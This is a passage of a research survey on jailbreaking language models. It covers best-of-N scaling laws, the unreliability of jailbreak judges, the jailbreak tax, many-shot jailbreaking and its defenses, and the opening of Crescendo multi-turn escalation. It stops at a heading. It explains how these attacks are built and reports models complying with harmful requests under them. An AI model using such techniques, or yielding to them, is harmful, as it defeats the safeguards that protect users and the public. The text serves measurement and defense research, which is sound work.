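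$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

Halder and colleagues describe the change as a crossover from polynomial to exponential growth. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so "exponential" refers to the decline in failures.

Their explanation depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have a *p* arbitrarily close to zero, then μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest request has a nonzero chance of success, *p*ₘᵢₙ, then μ equals −log(1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ), and the exponential term takes over once N is large enough. On this account, strong adversarial text raises the minimum above zero. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' result that a test set without extremely hard requests doesn't produce a power law.

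Halder and colleagues used instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models, with Mistral-7B as the judge. According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the pattern was qualitatively consistent across models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and on both AdvBench and HarmBench. However, it did not appear on a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, where the curve stayed close to a power law even with the adversarial text. On Llama-3.2-3B, the curve clearly bent.

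They also propose a theoretical explanation based on spin glasses, disordered magnets that physicists use to study systems with many competing stable states. In it, a short adversarial text acts like a weak magnetic field and preserves the power law, while a long one acts like a strong field and makes the decline exponential. The simplified model has only two possible tokens. It shows how a crossover could arise, but it is not direct evidence that real language models work this way.

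### Biroli's barrier model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed power law and the usual interpretation of the crossover. The work starts from a formula for the chance that one altered version of a request succeeds:

$$p=e^{-A-h/T}$$

*A* is a barrier that stays the same however an attacker alters the request, *h* is an extra barrier that varies at random with each alteration, and *T* is the temperature setting. Across requests, *A* follows a normal distribution. For each request, *h* follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common, and its typical size differs between requests. Five numbers describe a given model: the average and spread of *A*, the average and spread of the quantity that sets the typical size of *h* (on a logarithmic scale), and the correlation between *A* and that quantity.

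As before, averaging over alterations gives each request a single per-attempt success rate. The logarithm of that rate is approximately normal across requests, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law would need. Failures therefore decline with a steeper exponent as N grows. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off. This would explain the slight bend that Hughes and colleagues saw on GPT-4o and the forecasts that came out too low, although other distributions could also produce them.

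The formula also covers an attacker who sends each altered version more than once. At first, resending a version helps about as much as making a new one. After roughly 6 sends on Qwen2.5-3B, or 15 on Gemma-2-9B, resending helps less, because a version with a high random barrier keeps that barrier every time it is sent.

Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the limited size of test sets. Among the four made-up requests, only the hardest still has a substantial chance of failure after 10,000 attempts, so from then on the average follows that request's exponential curve. By 100,000 attempts, the average success rate is above 99.99%. A longer list would probably contain even harder requests, and the average would keep rising slowly for longer. Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets from the list of requests. Small subsets turned exponential earlier than larger ones, as expected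 if the crossover comes from running out of hard requests.

The experiments used five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and up to 400 AdvBench requests. For the two safety-trained Qwen models, Biroli fitted the formula to results from at most 100 altered versions of each request, then forecast the results of a separate attack with up to 10,000. Across three ways of labeling replies as harmful, the forecast failure rate was typically off by a factor of at most about 1.2, compared with 1.3 to just under 2 for the Beta method and 1.4 to 20 for a plain power law. These errors have less effect on the forecast success rate when a model is already easy to break. If the true failure rate is 1%, doubling it lowers the forecast success rate only from 99% to 98%.

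The evidence is still quite narrow. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent a request's words inside the model, which requires white-box access, rather than altering the request's letters as best-of-N does. A separate check with letter changes showed the same structure. The formula also can't hold at temperature 0. It implies that practically every attempt would fail there, but best-of-N still worked on the commercial models of 2024 at that setting.

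The crossover point also depends heavily on the judge. For the safety-trained Qwen2.5-3B, it came at around 100 attempts with a lenient judge. With a stricter judge, it did not occur within the experiment's 10,000 attempts, and the fitted formula put it at about 20,000. Because changing only the judge moves the crossover this far, it is hard to treat it as a fixed property of the model.

None of this directly refutes Halder and colleagues, because Biroli's formula does not cover iterative attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN. But the same explanation might extend to their results. If adversarial text makes every request easier, a test set runs out of hard requests sooner, and the curve bends within the measured range. With a stronger model, more requests would stay hard and the curve would not bend, as was the case for GPT-Turbo-4.5.

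The two explanations predict different results for a longer list of requests. If strong adversarial text gives every possible request some minimum chance of success, then as the list grows, the crossover should settle at about the same N. If the list merely lacks harder requests, the crossover should keep moving to a higher N. Repeating Biroli's subset experiment with GCG would help decide between them.

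### What a defender can forecast

A developer can use a small test without settling this dispute. Both Halder and colleagues and Biroli describe conditions in which failures decline faster than a fixed power law, and the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues were too low more often than too high. A power-law forecast is therefore more likely to understate the risk from a large attack than to exaggerate it. The error has usually been a few percentage points over a tenfold increase in attempts, but the choice of formula matters more over a hundredfold increase.

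There is one important case in which the forecasts would be too high. The Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% eventually. Some requests may really be impossible for a given attack, for instance because a filter catches every version. Feng and colleagues allow for this with an extra parameter, π, for the share of such requests:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx(1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

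Success then levels off at 1 − π. A small test can't measure π reliably, because 100 failures look the same whether *p* is zero or one in a million. Hughes and colleagues suggest that best-of-N may eventually break any request, but this is an extrapolation for requests that 10,000 attempts didn't break.

Any forecast also depends on the requests, the attack and the judge used to produce it. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted α and β are not universal constants and may change with the set of requests. An average can also hide differences in severity. Biroli points out that, for the same average barrier, a wide spread makes a model weaker against a few attempts but stronger against very many, because a few requests have extremely high barriers. It is much better for those to be requests about biological weapons than requests for rude jokes.

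The most useful thing a developer can do is repeat attempts on the same request, because a single attempt at each request gives the average *p* but not how much *p* varies between requests. The table shows how the success of a hypothetical attack could grow with more attempts, depending on how unequal the requests are. The attack has the same 0.17% average as Franco's test of Claude Opus 4.8, and β is set to keep that average in the two Beta cases.

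| Spread of difficulty | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request equally hard | 16% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.4 | 13% | 49% | 78% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.1 | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The three cases differ little at 100 attempts but widely at 10,000. An α of 0.4 is within the range that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the commercial models of 2024, while 0.1 is well below it. A developer could distinguish the cases by sending each request perhaps a few hundred times and checking how the successes cluster across requests, but the average success rate is so low that this would need a long list of requests.

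## What counts as a successful jailbreak

A best-of-N test counts a request as broken if the judge flags even one reply, so each extra attempt raises the chance of a false positive as well as a real success. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive follows the same formula as the chance of a real success, with *f* in place of *p*.

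If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that refuses every time would still have a reported jailbreak success rate of 1% after 100 attempts, about 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. Keeping that rate below 1% at 10,000 attempts would require a judge error rate of about one in a million.

To be 95% confident that a judge's error rate is below one in 10,000, a researcher would need about 30,000 harmless replies without a single false flag, and nobody checks judges that closely. Reading the flagged replies is much easier, since in this example a test with 159 requests would produce only about 160 false flags among 1.6 million replies. Hughes and colleagues reviewed their flagged replies by hand, and Biroli's work also includes a human audit.

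The review is most reliable if the attack continues after the first flag. If the attack stops at a false positive, removing that flag makes the request count as a failure, even though a later attempt might have succeeded.

The 63% figure depends on the errors being independent, and real errors probably cluster. A judge rarely scores a plain refusal as compliance, but it may repeatedly misclassify replies to the same odd request. False successes would then affect fewer requests than the formula predicts.

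### How often judges are wrong

Measured error rates are far higher than one in 10,000. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judge models with human labels on 300 conversations, and the best judge wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one false success on about 72% of requests.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human votes on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, and 84% of its flags were correct. Three general-purpose language models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies, though 81% to 94% of their flags were correct. The same replies could therefore produce very different success rates depending on the judge.

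A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, also depends on how common harmful replies are. If one of 10,000 replies is harmful and the judge flags both it and one harmless reply, half its flags are wrong, even though 9,999 of its verdicts are right. A precision of 84% on a small, mixed sample therefore can't be assumed to hold in a best-of-N run where nearly every reply is a refusal.

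Judges also miss successful jailbreaks. When Gao added only a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies, the general-purpose judges reversed 39% to 88% of their verdicts. These misses matter less when attempts are repeated, because if a request yields several harmful replies, the judge needs to catch only one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied this problem for best-of-N and four other attacks, using 6,642 human-labeled replies from four open-weight models. On a balanced sample, four widely used judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest after.

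The near-chance accuracy applies to disputed replies, because the sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged and so left out most of the easy refusals. Disputed replies are, however, the ones that decide a best-of-N result. The correction multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, which lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged replies, since only one has to be a real success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request.

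Another remedy is to run the judge more than once on the same reply and count a success only if all the judgments agree, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes. This removes errors that come from randomness in the judge, but not those it makes consistently. A panel of different judges doesn't reliably remove consistent errors either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests where human labels showed they were wrong.

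### Refusal phrases and stricter judges

The crudest judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can be misleading. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

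Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden requests and a scoring method. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, otherwise 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5:

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

The score runs from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a specific and convincing one. On 1,361 replies that people had also rated, phrase matching overstated the human score by an average of 0.48. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01 on average. The replies came from now-obsolete models, so those averages are weak evidence of the judges' accuracy today.

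*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges of jailbreak success: phrase matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. It tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests. Translating the requests into languages with little online text succeeded in 96% of cases according to phrase matching, but in 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. Many of the replies only translated the request back into English.

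In a separate experiment, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, without any jailbreak. They collected 100 replies to each at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, so phrase matching gave a success rate of 100%. The classifier gave 80% and the Qwen3 judge 50%. An informal manual review found about 42%. With one reply per request, all three automatic judges had given 0%.

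Nguyen and colleagues leave open why more samples yield more successes. Safety training may have made harmful answers rare without eliminating them, so repeated sampling eventually produces one. Alternatively, more samples may just produce more incoherent replies that the judge misclassifies as successes. Some replies were indeed nonsense containing words from the request.

The manual review suggests that some of the measured successes are real and others are artifacts. It found real successes for about 21 of the 50 requests, when there should have been almost none if artifacts explained everything. But phrase matching was wrong about more than half of the requests. The review is weak evidence for the exact proportions because it relied on one author's subjective judgment. Several people labeling the saved replies independently would give a better answer.

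### Whether success still grows

Stricter judging lowers the success rate, but the rate still rises with N. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent unchanged requests to Llama-3.1-8B up to 1,000 times at temperature 1. Under a version of the StrongREJECT judge, the success rate was 12% after one attempt, 31% after 10, 56% after 100 and 71% after 1,000.

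Two people checked 400 flagged replies from several attacks to find out whether false flags explained this kind of growth. Only 59% of the flags were correct when the model had given a single reply, and 54% when just one of many replies to a request had been flagged. After correcting for false flags, GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B still rose from 25% with one reply to 62% with 50 replies to the same prompt. Most of the broken requests had several flagged replies, so the flags were unlikely to all be false.

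The published correction seems too mild. It lowered the single-reply rate from 32% to 25%, which implies a precision of almost 80% instead of 59%. But the success rate still rises with more replies under a much harsher correction. Multiplying the original rates by 59% and 54%, as if every success with 50 replies depended on a single flag, gives 19% for one reply and 35% for 50. The increase may not hold at 10,000 attempts, where false flags have far more chances to accumulate.

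High temperatures make the results harder to interpret. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent each request unchanged to Llama 2-7B 50 times at temperature 2 and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same list of requests, with a different judge. However, Beyer and colleagues found that replies from Llama-3.1-8B quickly became incoherent as the temperature rose towards 2. Some requests on the list were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The 83% is therefore poor evidence of danger, but it is a reason to require that an attack with 50 attempts beat 50 plain resends.

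### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT doesn't test whether an answer is correct, and a convincing answer can still be wrong. One of the attacks it rated most effective is PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. But Souly and colleagues noticed that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to lower a model's scores on ordinary questions.

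Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and compared the accuracy of their answers with that of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

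The calculation leaves out refusals, so an attack that rarely succeeds can still have a low tax. PAIR reduced accuracy the most, by up to 92% on grade-school mathematics. TAP, a related attack that explores several rewrites at once, also caused large losses. Many-shot prompts reduced accuracy only slightly, but in one test they got past refusals on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. The eight attacks tested did not include best-of-N or gradual escalation.

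Nikolić and colleagues also tested real safety training by rewording mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of them, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The drop was no smaller for larger Llama models.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern on newer models. The Anthropic team applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Complicated ciphers reduced accuracy the most, partly because weaker models couldn't decode them, and reasoning declined more than recall of facts. GCG suffixes had almost no effect on accuracy for any of the models.

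The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. PAIR can change a question and lose details when rewriting it, and a stronger target model can't recover them. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which keep the question intact for any model that can read it. They also tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. Multiple-choice questions could still understate the loss on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, the average loss was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals.

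Best-of-N leaves the request readable and adds no story or cipher, so it probably lowers the quality of a strong model's answers only slightly. Small models may lose more quality, since they have to work out the scrambled words.

### What a test should report

A description of the attack budget should state the number of attempts per request, whether the attack stops at the first flag, and how well plain resending does with the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared a rewriting attack with DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested science fiction, on the Vicuna model. When rewriting got up to 25 replies and DeepInception got one, rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. With at most five replies each, DeepInception had the higher rate, 66% to 16%, although the rewriting attack had also been cut from five parallel searches to one.

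A report should give the judge's exact model, instructions, threshold for success and error rates on human-labeled replies. Those error rates should be measured on the same attack and target as the reported result, because a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make the comparison unfair. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false flags on one system and misses more successes on the other.

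Severity should be graded separately from compliance. The five-level scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which runs from outright refusal to full compliance, would rate full compliance with a request for a mild insult above a hedged, partial answer about a nerve agent. *ATTCK-R* instead had people distinguish between no violation, a violation and a severe violation, and Zhang and colleagues also counted severity in their tests of defenses. Correctness matters more for some harms than for others. Faulty instructions for a weapon may be useless, but a threatening letter can do harm even if the model writes it badly.

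Finally, a report should show that the attempts differed, by giving the temperature, the number of distinct prompts and, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, the number of distinct replies to each request.

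## Many-shot jailbreaking: filling the context with examples

A many-shot attacker sends one very long prompt full of examples, instead of the many short prompts used in best-of-N. The attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, the model will usually give the French for it, even without being told to translate. The examples don't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while they are in the context.

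Researchers had already jailbroken models with a few harmful examples. Once context windows had grown long enough, Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested the attack with hundreds.

### The attack on Claude 2.0

The team generated its examples with a "helpful-only" model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The model wrote about 10,000 harmful questions in four categories, along with compliant answers. Each question-and-answer pair is one shot. The team shuffled the shots and formatted them as a conversation leading up to the real request, so the target model receives answers it never wrote as if they were its own.

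The main target was Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. Anthropic reports that the attack failed with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. The table shows the share of harmful replies to four kinds of request, as judged by a classifier that agreed with human labels about 98% of the time.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
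| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

"Consistently" overstates these results, since many requests were still refused even with 205 shots. The word better fits a different test, in which the shots showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions. About 8 of those shots produced insults more than half the time, and 256 did so more than 90% of the time. On the harmful requests, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

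The team also gave five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. With about 128 shots, all five gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. The weakness was therefore not specific to one company's training. But a one-word answer is much easier to copy from a pattern than a page of instructions, so this result is weaker evidence of how models handle dangerous requests.

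An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon presumably doesn't have a few hundred good examples of such instructions, so Anthropic tested shots on different topics from the final request. When the request was about deception, shots about discrimination alone didn't work, but shots from every category except deception worked about as well as shots on deception itself. In most other categories the mismatch reduced success, though success still rose with the number of shots. A sufficiently long and varied set of examples might therefore work for almost any request.

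Other members of the team repeated the attack on HarmBench with separate code. With 128 shots, it succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for PAIR, the best earlier black-box attack. The team filled the prompts with compliant replies from other models that HarmBench's creators had published, so it didn't need a helpful-only model to generate them.

### The power law

Counting successes reveals little when an attack almost always fails. Anthropic therefore also took harmful replies written in advance and calculated how likely the model was to produce them. The result followed this formula:

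$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful reply}\mid n\text{ shots})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left-hand side is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, averaged over requests and over selections of shots. It is zero if the model is certain to give exactly that reply, and grows as the reply becomes less likely. For answers several paragraphs long, it runs into the hundreds because any exact wording of a long text is very improbable. The important measure is how far it falls as *n* grows.

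*C* measures the model's initial reluctance. With one shot, the left-hand side is *C* + *K*. (At zero shots, the formula gives infinity. The team also fitted a version that replaces *n* with 1 + *n*/*n*₍c₎, which stays finite and fits better when there are few shots.) The exponent α measures how fast the examples take effect. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of shots halves the difference between the left-hand side and *K*.

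The curve can't fall below *K*, however many shots are used. When *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Treating *K* as zero is a reasonable approximation for a yes-or-no answer, whose probability can approach 100%. *K* can't be exactly zero for a long answer, because even a fully compliant model could word the answer in many ways.

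On harmless tasks, the probability of the right answer also rose with the number of examples, along the same kind of curve. The team found this by testing the model from which Claude 2.0 was made on six standard sets of questions, covering logic, trivia and common sense among other things. Anthropic takes this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to bad behavior. If so, it would be hard to remove the jailbreak without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

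A simplified model shows how such a curve could arise. Suppose that one part of the network extracts a summary *v*ᵢ from each shot and passes on the average:

$$h_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

With few shots, the average depends heavily on which ones the prompt happens to contain. With more shots it settles towards a stable value *v*, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel, so the remaining effect depends on the squared error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. If *f* is the chance of a harmful reply given this average, and *c* is a constant, then

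$$\mathbb{E}[f(h_n)]\approx f(v)+\frac{c}{n}$$

This is a power law with an exponent of 1. The real exponents vary between tasks and models, so the argument shows only that averaging over examples can produce this kind of curve. The resemblance between harmful and harmless tasks is also suggestive but not conclusive, because quite different processes can produce power laws. The best-of-N power law, for example, comes from differences in difficulty between requests.

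Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones tended to have larger exponents and so needed fewer shots. Anthropic attributes this to larger models generally being better at learning from their prompts. If so, the attack would get stronger as models improve, unless developers countered it. But on two harmless benchmarks, with an older family of models, a formula with the same exponent for every size fitted the results well, and only the floor changed with size.

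### Why more training only delayed the attack

The formula gives developers a way to tell a lasting defense from a temporary one. Suppose *K* is zero and the attack starts to work once the left-hand side falls to some level *L*. The number of shots needed is then

$$n=\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The number of shots required grows in proportion to *C* to the power 1/α. If α is 0.5, training that doubles *C* multiplies the number of shots by 4. An attacker with enough room in the context window can supply them. To stop the attack at every length, training would have to bring α close to zero or raise *K*.

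Anthropic found that training changed only *C*. Both supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) made the model less likely to comply when the prompt contained few shots, but adding shots raised that likelihood as quickly as before. Anthropic then trained the model specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten shots followed by harmless replies. In tests with up to 30 shots, *C* rose again and α hardly changed.

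How long a higher *C* delays a successful attack depends heavily on α. Doubling *C* multiplies the required shots by 4 if α is 0.5, but by 1,024 if α is 0.1. The delay also depends on the size of the context window. A million-token window holds about 2,900 shots of the length Anthropic used (roughly 340 tokens each), 14 times as many as the longest prompts in the table. With α at 0.5, *C* would have to rise almost fourfold to offset that increase. Anthropic accepts that a higher *C* might be enough for a product with a limited window, but warns that an attacker could lower it again by adding another jailbreak.

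Two defenses that change the prompt gave very different results on 205-shot prompts, which succeeded 61% of the time without them. Putting 20 examples of Claude 2.0 refusing harmful questions before the prompt reduced success only to 54%. Putting a short warning before the prompt and another after it, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse, reduced success to 2%. The team didn't measure how often the warnings made the model refuse harmless requests. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that it had already put some mitigations on its own systems and had briefed other developers before publishing.

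### Later defenses

Nina Panickssery, one of Anil's co-authors, later co-wrote *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which disputes the conclusion about training. She and Ackerman fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. This flattened the slope in all four of their tests, and in some cases more shots made the harmful reply less likely.

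The training also improved the replies. When the prompt contained 48 shots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 56% of the original model's replies to one set of harmful questions appropriate, compared with 98% of the trained model's. In a test that used insults, the figure rose from 4% to 100%. The trained model could still learn a harmless number task from examples, and it refused fewer innocent requests than the original. In long, friendly conversations, however, judges preferred the original model's style.

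They also tested a simpler measure, which removes the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Attackers can still invent their own labels, but those look less like a real conversation. Without any training, this stopped nearly every jailbreak on the three sets of harmful questions, though many of the insults still got through. The result may not hold for stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model sometimes failed to interpret the new labels. On Claude 2.0, unusual labels left the slope unchanged and, if anything, helped the attack. Anthropic found that even labels such as "banana" and "orange" came to resemble the real ones in the model's internal processing after a few exchanges.

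Training flattened the slope in Ackerman and Panickssery's study but not in Anthropic's. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels in their training examples. The length of the training prompts is another likely reason. Anthropic trained on at most 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so it measured how well the training carried over to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful exchanges, or 65 insults, and tested on no more than 48.

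On one set of questions, they project that the attack would start to work against the trained model at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They describe that as four times the model's context limit, which they give as 8,192 tokens, but other researchers have run the same model with a 128,000-token window, which would easily fit the attack. The training is clearly useful, but the experiment doesn't establish that it would stop a full-length attack.

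In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that takes less compute, which adds one harmful question and a refusal to the end of the prompt, after the attacker's request. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the success rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 4.2%. The same example reduced it only to 58% at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. This probably explains why Anthropic's 20 refusals had so little effect, since they came before 205 examples of compliance, while one of its warnings came last. The extra example took about 0.05 seconds to process and caused hardly any additional refusals of harmless requests.

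Chen and colleagues also found that as they increased the shots from 1 to 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the internal representation of a harmful question moved steadily away from the region typical of harmful requests and towards the one for harmless requests. They argue that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning, in which each harmful answer pushes the model slightly further and the final refusal pushes it back.

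The drift is good evidence that the effect builds gradually. The explanation of the defense is less convincing. These models process text from left to right, so an example after the question can't change how the model represented the question. It can only affect what comes later, including the reply. A simpler explanation is that the refusal is the last thing the model reads before it starts to write.

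### Whether the examples need to be harmful

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that the content of the examples often doesn't matter, although it should if the model learns from them. They tested Llama and Qwen models from 2024 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and varied their content. When they filled the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 shots, success depended mainly on the length, not the number of shots.

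Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Repeating a single exchange hundreds of times also worked about as well, as did placeholder text in mock Latin. Varying the topics gave no consistent advantage, contrary to Anthropic's result. As the context grew, the success rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the context limit.

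In-context learning could explain why the harmless exchanges worked, since they still show an assistant that answers every question, but it can't easily explain why the mock Latin did. Kim and colleagues conclude that long contexts themselves weaken safety training. However, their main experiments opened with a malicious instruction, "Secret Role", that is itself a kind of jailbreak. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, although attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. The results therefore show that filler can help another jailbreak work, but not that filler is a jailbreak by itself.

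In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), long text related to the harmful request raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B much more than random web code did. This disagrees with the results of Kim and colleagues, who also tested that model, possibly because the two teams used different prompts around the filler. In the same paper, attacks on a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o worked better when the harmful goal came at the beginning of the prompt, whereas a many-shot prompt puts it at the end.

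The evidence best fits two separate effects, one from the pattern in the examples and one from the prompt's length. A useful next experiment would fill a prompt with mock Latin and check whether the question's internal representation drifts as it did for Chen and colleagues. If it does, the drift is not specific to harmful examples.

### Newer models

The attack was much weaker on the commercial models that followed Claude 2.0. Hughes and colleagues built a 100-shot prompt from harmful replies they had already obtained with other jailbreaks. On its own, the prompt succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 41% for a hundred best-of-N attempts. The team used it mainly to strengthen best-of-N.

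Chen and colleagues report similar figures for two other commercial models. Without their defense, many-shot prompts succeeded on 10.2% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and 10.5% of those to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025. The results table lists these as 32-shot tests, but the shot count may be wrong, because the paper's text attributes the table's success rates for Llama and Qwen to longer prompts. In a separate 256-shot test, the attack succeeded on 10.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of those to DeepSeek-V3.

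Some of these successes may not be real. A many-shot prompt contains hundreds of harmful answers, and a model may repeat parts of them without answering the new question. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier for harmful text, doesn't reliably distinguish this repetition from a new harmful answer. Chen and colleagues used the same classifier as their main judge. Repetition doesn't account for the whole effect, though. With StrongREJECT as the judge, replies from unmodified models still became more harmful as the number of shots rose from 0 to 256.

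It is unclear why the success rates fell. Developers knew about the attack by early 2024 and could have trained against it, changed the prompts behind the scenes, or both. The tests also used different examples. Anthropic's were written for the purpose, while others came from public data that newer models may have seen in training. Also, 256 shots fill only a small part of the longest context windows. None of these experiments comes near a million tokens, so their low success rates don't prove that a much longer prompt would fail.

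### What an attacker needs

Many-shot jailbreaking takes little skill but some preparation. Its basic form needs access through an API, which lets a program send text to a model, because the chat websites of 2024 didn't let users insert invented replies into a conversation's history. Users could still paste a transcript with made-up labels into an ordinary message, but the results were less certain.

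Producing the examples takes the most effort. Writing 70,000 tokens by hand would be like writing a short novel, so most attackers would need public data or an open-weight model with its safety training removed. Once they have a varied set of examples, they can reuse it and change only the final question, which isn't possible with a successful best-of-N prompt.

An attacker who can generate the examples already has a model that answers harmful questions, and for many purposes that model would be good enough. Jailbreaking another model is worthwhile mainly when it can do something the first one can't.

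## Crescendo: gradual escalation over several turns

In Crescendo, the target model writes most of the text the attack needs, whereas a many-shot attacker has to find hundreds of harmful answers to put in the prompt. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft published the attack in April 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker opens with a harmless question about the general subject. Each later message asks for something a little closer to the goal and refers to what the model has just written instead of saying what the attacker wants.

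In one Crescendo example, the goal was to get instructions for an improvised weapon. The conversation began with wartime history, moved on to a weapon the model had mentioned, and ended with a question about how people made it at the time. Gemini Ultra answered, although it had refused when asked directly.

If the model refuses a question, the attacker withdraws it, rewords it and tries again. Some chatbots let users edit an earlier message, which also removes the refusal from the conversation. Where editing wasn't possible, the team started a new chat. Removing the refusal probably helps the attacker a lot, since Chen and colleagues stopped most many-shot attacks on one model by adding a single example of a refusal at the end of the prompt.

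The team tried ten forbidden tasks by hand on seven models from 2023 and 2024, with at most four attempts per task. It succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, failing only to get a drug recipe from Gemini Ultra. The team could also continue a conversation after it succeeded, and in one case got ChatGPT to adapt an extremist text to readers in a particular city.

### Why filters miss it

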